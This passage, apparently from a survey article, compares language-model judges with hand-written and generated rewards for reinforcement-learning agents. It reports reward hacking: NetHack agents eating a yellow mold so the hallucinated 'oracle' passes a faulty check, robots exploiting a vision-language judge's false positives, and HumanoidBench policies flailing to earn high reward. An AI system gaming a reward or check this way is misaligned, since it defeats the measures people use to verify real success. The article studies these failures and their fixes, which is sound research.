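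An average lead of 3.6 points across four domains could come from a 14.5-point lead in one domain and ties in the other three. NetHack is a plausible candidate for that domain, since Motif's agents had already outscored agents trained on the game score, which nobody designed as a training reward.

The Meta-World figure also comes from a judge that the researchers had trained further. With the unmodified PaliGemma, agents succeeded on Sweep Into only 15 percent of the time. The claim that "only comparisons worked in every domain" is therefore true for the average over the three Meta-World tasks, but not for each task.

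To find out why the judge failed, Klissarov and colleagues measured PaliGemma's perplexity on captions of images from the task. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. PaliGemma's perplexity was 16.03, which means it was on average as uncertain about each piece of the caption as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options. They took this as a sign that PaliGemma didn't understand the images well.

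The researchers then had GPT-4o write captions for images from the task and trained PaliGemma to produce the same captions. About 100 images were enough for a large improvement, and the agents' success rate on Sweep Into eventually rose to roughly 70 percent. The captions contained no preference labels, so PaliGemma apparently got better at judging the images by learning what they showed. Its results on four general tests of image understanding changed by only a few percentage points, and one of them improved. When they instead trained PaliGemma to control the robot directly, it lost most of its general abilities.

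The two kinds of reward are close on average with or without this extra training, but a rough calculation shows that the small lead of the judge's reward depends on it. If the training raised success on Sweep Into from 15 to 70 percent and left the other two tasks unchanged, it added about 18 points to the Meta-World average and 4.6 points to the average over all domains. Without it, the judge's reward would have scored about 85.3 overall, one point below the human-designed rewards.

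Klissarov and colleagues write that people can always put expert knowledge into a reward function, and that they included the comparison only to put the judge's performance in context. They also warn that an imperfect judge can give contradictory preferences and may miss small steps of progress. They believe this is the main reason some agents failed when the unmodified PaliGemma was the judge.

A better judge might make the extra training unnecessary. Agents trained with Llama 3.2-V, a larger vision-language model, did significantly better on Meta-World than agents trained with PaliGemma. Both models were released in 2024, and current models are much stronger.

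### Did the image judge compare anything?

The prompts for the text domains ask the judge which of two descriptions is more likely to bring progress, with "none" as a third option. The Meta-World prompt shows one image and asks whether the image satisfies the task. After the judge answers, it asks the same question about a second image. It never asks which image is better, and the paper doesn't explain how the two answers become a preference.

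The simplest rule would be to prefer an image with a "yes" over one with a "no", and to record "no preference" when the answers are the same. Suppose there are four images from Sweep Into: the gripper in the air, the cube halfway to the hole, the cube at the edge, and the cube in the hole. If the judge answers correctly, only the last image gets a "yes". Of the six possible pairs, the three that include this image would get a preference, and the other three would be ties. The labels would contain the same information as a sparse success check.

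One could also compare the probability the model gives to "yes" for each image. This could order all six pairs, because the probability might be higher for a cube at the edge than for one halfway there. But this method would still score each image separately and then turn the scores into a preference.

Under both rules, the judge assesses the images one at a time, although the first image and answer stay in the prompt and could influence the second answer. The Meta-World results therefore support training a reward model on pairs of judgments, but they are weak evidence that asking a model to compare images works better than asking about each image separately. The scoring method used a similar question, "how much does the image achieve" the task, answered from 0 to 5. The most important difference between the two methods here may again be that only one trained a reward model.

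### How much help generated code needed

Code did poorly in the main experiment partly because the models that wrote it were weak and had little information. Klissarov and colleagues tested this on Meta-World with a stronger model, GPT-4o, and more information.

| Reward | Information available | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | Images | 0% ± 1% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Images and an expert demonstration | 79% ± 7% |
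| Code by Llama 3 70B | Robot's measurements | 0% ± 1% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | Robot's measurements and background knowledge | 10% ± 3% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Robot's measurements | 5% ± 3% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Robot's measurements and background knowledge | 76% ± 6% |
| Comparisons by PaliGemma | Images | 72% ± 8% |

The background knowledge describes how the environment works. GPT-4o needed either this knowledge or a demonstration to write a useful reward, and Llama 3 did poorly even with the knowledge. With the extra information, GPT-4o's code did as well as comparisons, since the differences between 72, 76 and 79 percent are within the margin of error.

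The comparisons came from a much smaller model that had no demonstration or access to the simulator's variables. However, it isn't clear whether the 72 percent comes from the unmodified PaliGemma or from the version trained on captions. The figure is close to the success rate on Sweep Into after that training. It is also the average over the three tasks that agents would reach with the unmodified PaliGemma if they always succeeded on two of them and 15 percent of the time on Sweep Into. If PaliGemma had the extra training, both methods had help from GPT-4o.

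The experiment doesn't include a search like Eureka's, so it shows what a model can write with a given amount of information, but not the best that generated code can do.

### Why agents can learn faster from the judge

Klissarov and colleagues also examined why the judge's reward works. Their explanation is that it resembles a value function, an estimate of future reward.

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 on success and 0 before that, with a discount factor of 0.99. For an agent that will succeed, an observation has a value of 0.82 at 20 steps before the end and 0.90 at 10 steps before the end. The environment's reward is zero at both points, but a judge that prefers the later observation ranks them in the same order as the value function. An agent normally has to learn these values by trial and error, as information about the final success slowly spreads back to earlier steps. With the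 judge's reward, much of this information is available from the start.

In Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World, the judge's reward correlated more strongly with the value function than with the environment's reward, and the correlation with the value function rose as the agent improved. For Wordle, the researchers wrote a nearly optimal policy in code and estimated its values by playing many games. The judge's reward correlated almost perfectly with these values.

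The correlation rises with the agent's skill, which makes sense because an open door has almost no value to an agent that can't yet find the goal and will probably fail anyway. The judge rates the door as a competent player would. This helps when the agent can learn to play that well, but it can mislead when the agent lacks the necessary abilities, as with the armor messages in Motif.

In a small grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The environment's reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, while the judge's reward marked picking up the key and opening the door as important. Agents trained on the judge's reward reached a high success rate in far fewer steps than agents trained on the environment's reward. The environment's reward is sparse, though, and a person could also reward the key and the door with a few lines of code.

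An existing theory, heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, describes how a good estimate of value can make a task easier. Let h(s′) be the estimate for the next state. The agent then learns from a modified reward and a smaller discount factor:

- new reward = r + (1 − λ) × γ × (the expected value of h(s′))
- new discount factor = λ × γ

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. The task is unchanged at 1, while at 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 100 steps, since 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Setting λ to 0.9 reduces the discount factor to 0.891 and this horizon to about nine steps. The agent then has less to work out, but errors in h affect what it learns. Shortening the horizon does less harm the closer h is to the value of the best policy.

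The agents in this study did not use this formula. They received only the judge's reward, not the environment's. So although the theory helps explain why a value-like reward speeds up learning, it doesn't guarantee that the agents learn the right behavior.

### Wordle with altered colors

The judge's knowledge of a familiar game can become a weakness if the rules change. Klissarov and colleagues created Eldrow, a version of Wordle in which the colors have different meanings. Without hints about the new rules, the judge's reward correlated very poorly with the value function of a good policy. When the researchers added hints to the prompt, the correlation returned to about its previous level.

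The ordinary Wordle prompt already explains what black, yellow and green mean, so the hints gave the judge roughly the same help with the altered game. The researchers measured only the correlation and did not report training agents on Eldrow. But the result suggests that a few sentences can correct a judge that reads the text accurately but applies the wrong rules. PaliGemma's problem with Sweep Into was in reading the images, so it required additional training.

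Perplexity was only a weak warning sign in this case. It was 5.06 for a description of the normal rules and 6.97 for the altered ones, a small increase given how much the quality of the reward dropped. Testing the judge on a few pairs with a known order would probably be a better check.

### Exploring NetHack without counting

Motif's counting rule, which reduces the reward for repeated messages, is hard to apply when observations almost never repeat exactly, as with camera images. Klissarov and colleagues tried to replace the rule by having the judge compare two sequences of observations instead of two single ones, and by changing the prompt to steer it away from repetitive sequences. Agents then did about as well as with the counting rule in game score, number of places explored and depth reached.

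This worked only when the judge labeled new experience while the agent was learning and the reward model received earlier observations as well as the current one. The researchers tried all four combinations of old or new labels, with or without the earlier observations, and performance collapsed in the other three.

A reward model needs history because it can't discourage repetition if it reads only the current message. The researchers say new labels are also necessary because the agent's behavior keeps changing. An agent may find a repetitive pattern that earns a high reward but doesn't appear in the old recordings, so the judge never rated it. The theory of heuristics also supports collecting new labels, because what matters is how accurate the estimate is in the situations that the current agent reaches.

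Old labels don't always fail. They were enough in Motif, where the counting rule prevented the loops.

Other researchers may have trouble reproducing this experiment because the prompt printed for it is the same as the ordinary NetHack prompt. It contains a question about two "short gameplay descriptions" but no instruction about repetition.

A separate test suggests that a system could also encourage exploration by using a language model's answers to reward an agent for reaching new places. The researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a 500-frame video of an agent exploring one room of a maze, followed by single images from a second episode. Gemini correctly identified the images from a part of the maze that the video had not shown. The test used only one small maze, and the researchers didn't train an agent on the answers.

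### Later comparisons between methods

No later study appears to have repeated the whole comparison, but some cover parts of it. Ni and colleagues tested several of the same kinds of reward on seven Meta-World tasks, including the three that Klissarov and colleagues used. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Push a ball into a goal | Sweep Into | Open a drawer | Average of all seven tasks |
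|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dense reward | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Code from Eureka | 100 | 86 | 100 | 75.5 |
| Code revised with a person's feedback | 97 | 96 | 96 | 74.2 |
| Hand-written sparse reward | 100 | 60 | 100 | 69.6 |
| Comparisons (RL-VLM-F) | 80 | 58 | 100 | 56.8 |
| Ratings (ERL-VLM) | 81 | 24 | 100 | 37.0 |
| Similarity (CLIP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

As in the earlier study, comparisons did better than judgments of single images, and similarity came last. But generated code did better than comparisons, and the hand-written dense reward clearly did best in this table. GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger model than Llama 3, wrote the code, and Eureka could try up to 20 programs per task.

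RL-VLM-F may also have had too few labels. It received 5,000 per task, while Wang and colleagues had allowed up to 20,000 on Sweep Into. When Ni and colleagues checked Gemini 2.0 Flash's labels for image pairs from all their tasks, 42 percent were correct, 16 percent were wrong and 43 percent showed no preference. RL-VLM-F discards these last labels, so it learns nothing from them. With short videos, 52 percent of the labels were correct and 34 percent showed no preference.

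On SoftGym's cloth, rope and water tasks, the order reversed, and RL-VLM-F's comparisons led to higher returns than Eureka's code, although the difference was small for water. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that progress with soft materials is easier to see than to compute. The hand-written reward still gave the best results of the three methods on every task.

Results on Sweep Into vary widely between studies. Agents trained on a model's comparisons succeeded 15 percent of the time with the unmodified PaliGemma, 58 percent in this experiment and 100 percent in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which counted the best checkpoint. The judge, the number of labels and the scoring rule all differed, so a single success rate for training on comparisons in this task would mean little.

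### Judging across more domains

In *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, Li and Zhong (2025) tested judges in six domains without training any agents. The judge saw the current situation and two possible actions, one optimal and one not, and had to choose the better one. This is harder than comparing two observations, because the judge must predict what each action will do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. QwQ and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

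| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking along a cliff (grid) | 33 | 77 | 91 | 100 |
| Key and locked door (grid) | 66 | 75 | 89 | 98 |
| Four rooms (grid) | 59 | 66 | 65 | 75 |
| Household tasks (text) | 49 | 67 | 78 | 83 |
| Crafting items (text) | 51 | 51 | 81 | 89 |
| Lifting an object (robot arm) | 55 | 67 | 55 | 56 |

The reasoning models did well in most of the grid and text domains, but no model did well with the robot arm when it had to judge from a written description of positions and movements. Vision-language models that saw an image did better on that task. The smaller models often preferred whichever action came first, a position bias like the one Müller and Kudenko found with images.

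Worked examples could make up for missing knowledge, as hints did in the altered version of Wordle. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy in the crafting domain from 51 to 93 percent, but lowered its accuracy in the four-room grid from 66 to 61 percent.

In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether a general model's estimates of progress carry over to new kinds of task better than a specially trained model's. Their benchmark has 2,454 sequences of actions and observations from five text environments: household tasks, science experiments, text adventures, online shopping and stacking blocks. After each step, the model scores progress toward the goal from 0 to 1. The correct score rises evenly from start to finish on expert sequences and stays at 0 on sequences of random actions.

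The researchers measured the error with a version of the EPIC distance that depends only on ρ, the correlation between predicted and correct scores:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and a prediction unrelated to the correct scores has an error of 0.71. An open language model with 20 billion parameters had an average error of 0.32 without any training on these tasks, compared with 0.54 for a score that rises over time. The model did best on text adventures (0.12) and worst on science experiments (0.39). Online shopping, the most similar of the five to MiniWob, was almost as hard (0.37).

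Small reward models trained on one environment did well there and much worse elsewhere. The one trained on shopping had an error of 0.24 on shopping and between 0.62 and 0.71 on the other four, so its scores were of little or no use outside shopping. On average, the error rose by 138 percent in new environments. A reward model trained on all five did slightly better than the general judge, at 0.28, but it needed training data from every environment.

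Shen and colleagues reduced the general model's error to 0.30 by having it list the relevant objects and their properties, such as a mug's location, for both the current situation and the goal. A program then measured how well the two lists matched. The improvement came mostly from household tasks, science experiments and shopping. The error rose for text adventures and stacking blocks, where asking the model directly for a score had already worked better.

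## What agents learn to exploit

A success rate doesn't show how an agent succeeded. In NetHack's oracle task, most agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward passed the success check by making their character hallucinate, without going down to the oracle.

### The hallucinated oracle

According to Klissarov and colleagues, the trick works as follows:

1. The agent survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster that contains a hallucinogen.
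2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse. The character starts to hallucinate, so monsters look like creatures from other parts of the game, such as a yeti.
3. The agent finds another monster and leaves it alone, even if the monster attacks. Normally the agent would fight.
4. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually looks like the oracle. The hand-written check detects an oracle nearby and gives the agent its 50 points.

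The flaw is in the hand-written check, but agents trained on the task's reward alone never found it, because they would have had to complete the whole sequence by chance before receiving any reward. Agents trained on the judge's reward alone learned to fight and survive, but gained nothing from triggering the check. Agents trained on both rewards had the skills to carry out the trick and were rewarded for it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behavior can lead to unacceptable behavior when added together.

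The agent may also have learned some of the steps directly from the judge's reward, whose highest-ranked messages include reports of kills and offers to eat a corpse. By the published weights, one success then counted as much as 5,000 messages with a reward of 1 each. But the term makes the task's reward sound a little better than it was, because the check was faulty from the start. A sufficiently capable agent might have exploited it without a judge.

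In the corrected task, which doesn't count successes that happen while the agent is hallucinating, agents trained on both rewards could still find the oracle. Agents trained on the judge's reward alone did only slightly better than those trained with the other methods. The researchers suggest that a hint about which of the dungeon's two branches leads to the oracle could help.

### Small and large changes to the prompt

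Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with almost the same meaning. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", told the judge to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement toward the goal. On the original oracle task, agents trained with both the resulting reward and the task's reward went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle.

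The two prompts led to similar results on the score task. There are many ways to raise the score, so a slight change in the judge's preferences matters less. The researchers tried only one rewording, so we don't know which change in wording made the difference or whether another harmless edit would bring the trick back.

Deliberate changes had more predictable effects. The hints about gold, stairs and fighting steered agents as intended. They also specified what the judge should never prefer. The gold hint, for example, ruled out preferring combat or going deeper.

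The judge applied these hints quite literally. With the combat hint, its reward encouraged the agent to attack its own pet, although the default reward had ranked such attacks among the worst events. With the gold hint, it favored the message "You hear someone counting money", although hearing this doesn't give the agent any gold.

### Why false positives do more harm

In the oracle task, code reported a success that hadn't happened. Judges also make this mistake, known as a false positive. A false negative is a real success that the judge misses.

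Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to place a nut on a peg. At every step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL evaluated the attempt so far to determine whether the robot had completed the task. During training, the agents received more and more reward from Qwen3-VL, but their true success rate stayed at zero in all five runs. Baumli and colleagues, by contrast, saw no such reward hacking within their training budget.

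False positives are so harmful because they can far outnumber correct rewards when successes are rare. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's attempts succeeds. A judge that recognizes every success but also approves 26 percent of failures gives about 27 rewards per 100 attempts, only one of them for a real success. If the judge instead missed 31 percent of successes but approved no failures, it would give fewer rewards, but all of them would be for the right behavior.

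The false positives often follow a pattern that an agent can exploit. In pick-and-place tasks, Qwen3-VL tended to report success as soon as the robot picked up the object, so an agent can get the full reward by doing only that and has no reason to learn the harder second half. If the false positives were random, the agent could still learn with enough practice, because success would earn 1 and failure only 0.26 on average. False negatives don't create a shortcut either. If the judge approves 69 percent of successes and no failures, success still earns 0.69 on average and failure earns nothing. False negatives become a serious problem mainly when the judge misses nearly every success, because the agent then has almost no reward to learn from.

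*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports a test with artificial errors in which performance dropped sharply as false positives became more common, while false negatives did much less damage.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity rewards in three games with sparse rewards: Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter and a navigation task in Minigrid. Agents received extra reward when their behavior resembled the current instruction in a walkthrough. Although the models that scored this resemblance had been fine-tuned on expert play, the reward made agents slightly worse in Montezuma's Revenge and much worse in the other two games. A bonus for novel observations, called DEIR, helped in all three. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to take a key and leave the room, it received similarity reward even for falling off cliffs. The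 models also gave high scores when the researchers played a recording backward or added "do not" to the instruction.

Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a program to isolate the effect of each type of error. One version left out a percentage of the correct rewards. Another kept them all but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The added rewards did more harm, although this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If a game has 10 subgoals and 1,000 locations, an error rate of 10 percent removes one reward in the first version and adds 100 in the second.

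Their remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once per instruction, when the similarity exceeds a strict threshold. It also reduces the reward for instructions that the model reports as fulfilled suspiciously often:

reward = max(1 − f, 0)

Here f is the share of steps in the previous round of practice at which the model marked the instruction as fulfilled. If the model marks "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 40 percent of steps, the reward falls to 0.6. Combined with DEIR, BiMI raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from about 0.18 to between 0.27 and 0.28. In Crafter, the strict threshold helped slightly, but subtracting f made the results worse.

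Another option is to require more confidence from the judge. *VLAW* (2026) describes a yes-or-no judge that approved too many failed robot attempts. To fix this, the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This significantly reduced false positives in a sample of 40 attempts they had labeled by hand.

### Tuning the instruction on a few demonstrations

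Gumbsch and colleagues reduce false positives by rewriting the judge's instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses 3 to 10 demonstrations with labels that show when the task is complete. It works as follows:

1. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning but end at different steps. A demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips, and those that end before the task is complete serve as examples of failure.
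2. The judge labels the clips using the current instruction.
3. A second vision-language model receives the instruction, a demonstration, the error rates and five misjudged clips. It then writes a new instruction.
4. The program keeps the new instruction if it gets a higher score than the old one.

The score is:

score = share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

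With these weights, one percentage point of false positives lowers the score as much as missing every success. But an instruction that makes the judge always answer "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds one rarely finds anything better. The researchers therefore run ten searches of 100 rounds each and keep the best result. The searches finish before the agent starts training, so they add no computation to judging its attempts.

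The table shows the judge's answers on the demonstration clips before and after tuning, in percent.

| Task | Unfinished clips approved | Finished clips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1 → 0 | 100 → 68.8 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3 → 0 | 0.6 → 14.9 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 → 0 | 0 → 41.3 |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4 → 0 | 33.3 → 6.7 |

With the original instruction for putting a nut on a peg, the judge approved clips of the unfinished task more often than clips of the finished task. An agent could therefore receive less reward, on average, for finishing the task than for stopping early.

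The zeros in the table are a best case because they come from the same demonstrations that the search used. The clips also contain only unfinished versions of good attempts, not real failures such as putting the can in the wrong container.

Most of the new instructions define success more precisely, for example by requiring that the can is in a compartment and the gripper has let go of it. Others are strange, including one that describes a blue stick as red. The researchers attribute this to how the model perceives the image. In a repeat of the search for a box-closing task, one instruction was for the judge to approve if the robot had lifted the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. Agents trained with different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates, but an instruction like this could easily reward the wrong behavior in another setting.

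In the main training experiments, the judge gave one reward at the end of each episode. Across four Meta-World tasks with ten runs each, Demo2Reward increased success rates by up to 40 percent compared with the original instructions. When the task was to push a mug under a coffee machine, it performed nearly as well as the true success reward.

The researchers also trained a physical robot to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20 percent higher than with the original instruction and similar to that of agents trained on a hand-written success check. That check measured only whether the gripper was close to a target position, so an empty gripper in the right place would also have passed.

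### Faults in hand-written rewards

Rewards written as code also fail in less obvious ways. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports trial-and-error design for all eight self-driving publications whose researchers described their process.

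Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, to write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Although the reward consists of only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, 53 percent of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one arrangement of food and water.

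One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. The participant therefore set the reward to 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

When food and water are nine steps apart, an agent on a lucky trip to the food earns 2.7 on the way there and about 10 while eating, then loses 9 while walking back thirsty. That totals about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, compared with about 0.3 per step for drinking.

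Most participants (83 percent) chose reward values by ranking how good each situation was, without considering how rewards add up over time. A judge that compares observations produces the same kind of ranking. If the agent receives the reward model's score unchanged, as in RL-VLM-F, even a judge that never makes a mistake can cause this problem.

Booth and colleagues also found that people overfit rewards to a particular learning algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 68 percent had discarded another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

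In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. An agent trained on a judge's reward may therefore beat one trained on a hand-written reward only because the hand-written reward suits a different algorithm or setting.

Agents also exploit rewards in established robot benchmarks, where the tasks are much more complex than the grid world. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that, like Eureka, have a language model write and revise reward code. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's hand-written reward. Two of the researchers watched all nine and judged their movement unnatural. The robots flailed wildly instead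 of walking or crawling normally.

The researchers programmed two policies by hand to confirm that the hand-written reward was at fault. One hopped while facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. In another benchmark, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the hand-written reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

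### Finding and repairing the faults

A suspected fault in code is fairly easy to confirm and fix. The hopping robot example proved that the walking reward was flawed, and it required no training. One extra condition removed the hallucination trick. In a small grid world, a program can calculate the best policy and show that an agent following it never eats. Knowing what to look for is harder, since few people would expect an agent to find an oracle by eating a mold.

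Researchers can't correct a reward model by editing a line of code, but they can inspect what it rewards. When Klissarov and colleagues ranked NetHack messages by their reward, they noticed that the judge tended to choose longer ones. This check is harder with images, because there is no short list to read. To fix a flaw by changing the prompt, researchers also have to relabel the data and retrain both the reward model and the agent. The experiment with the reworded prompt shows that the effect on behavior can be hard to predict.

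Some tests work for both kinds of reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between different sets of behavior, though the result is only as reliable as those preferences.

Researchers can also record a second measure of success that the agent never receives. Gumbsch and colleagues used one to see that their agent's reward was rising even though it never completed the task. In a simulator, the second measure can be a hand-written check. On a physical robot, it is often a person's judgment, although people also miss things. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the correlation between people's ratings of task completion and the benchmark's score was 0.78 for Meta-World but only 0.26 for HumanoidBench, where success depends on quantities such as speed that are hard to judge from a video.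 It recommends giving these measurements to a model when the model acts as the judge.

A second measure helps only if it doesn't share the fault. In the same study, a vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers noticed the problem when they watched the clips, and then rendered them again. Another model scoring the same clips would have lacked the same information.
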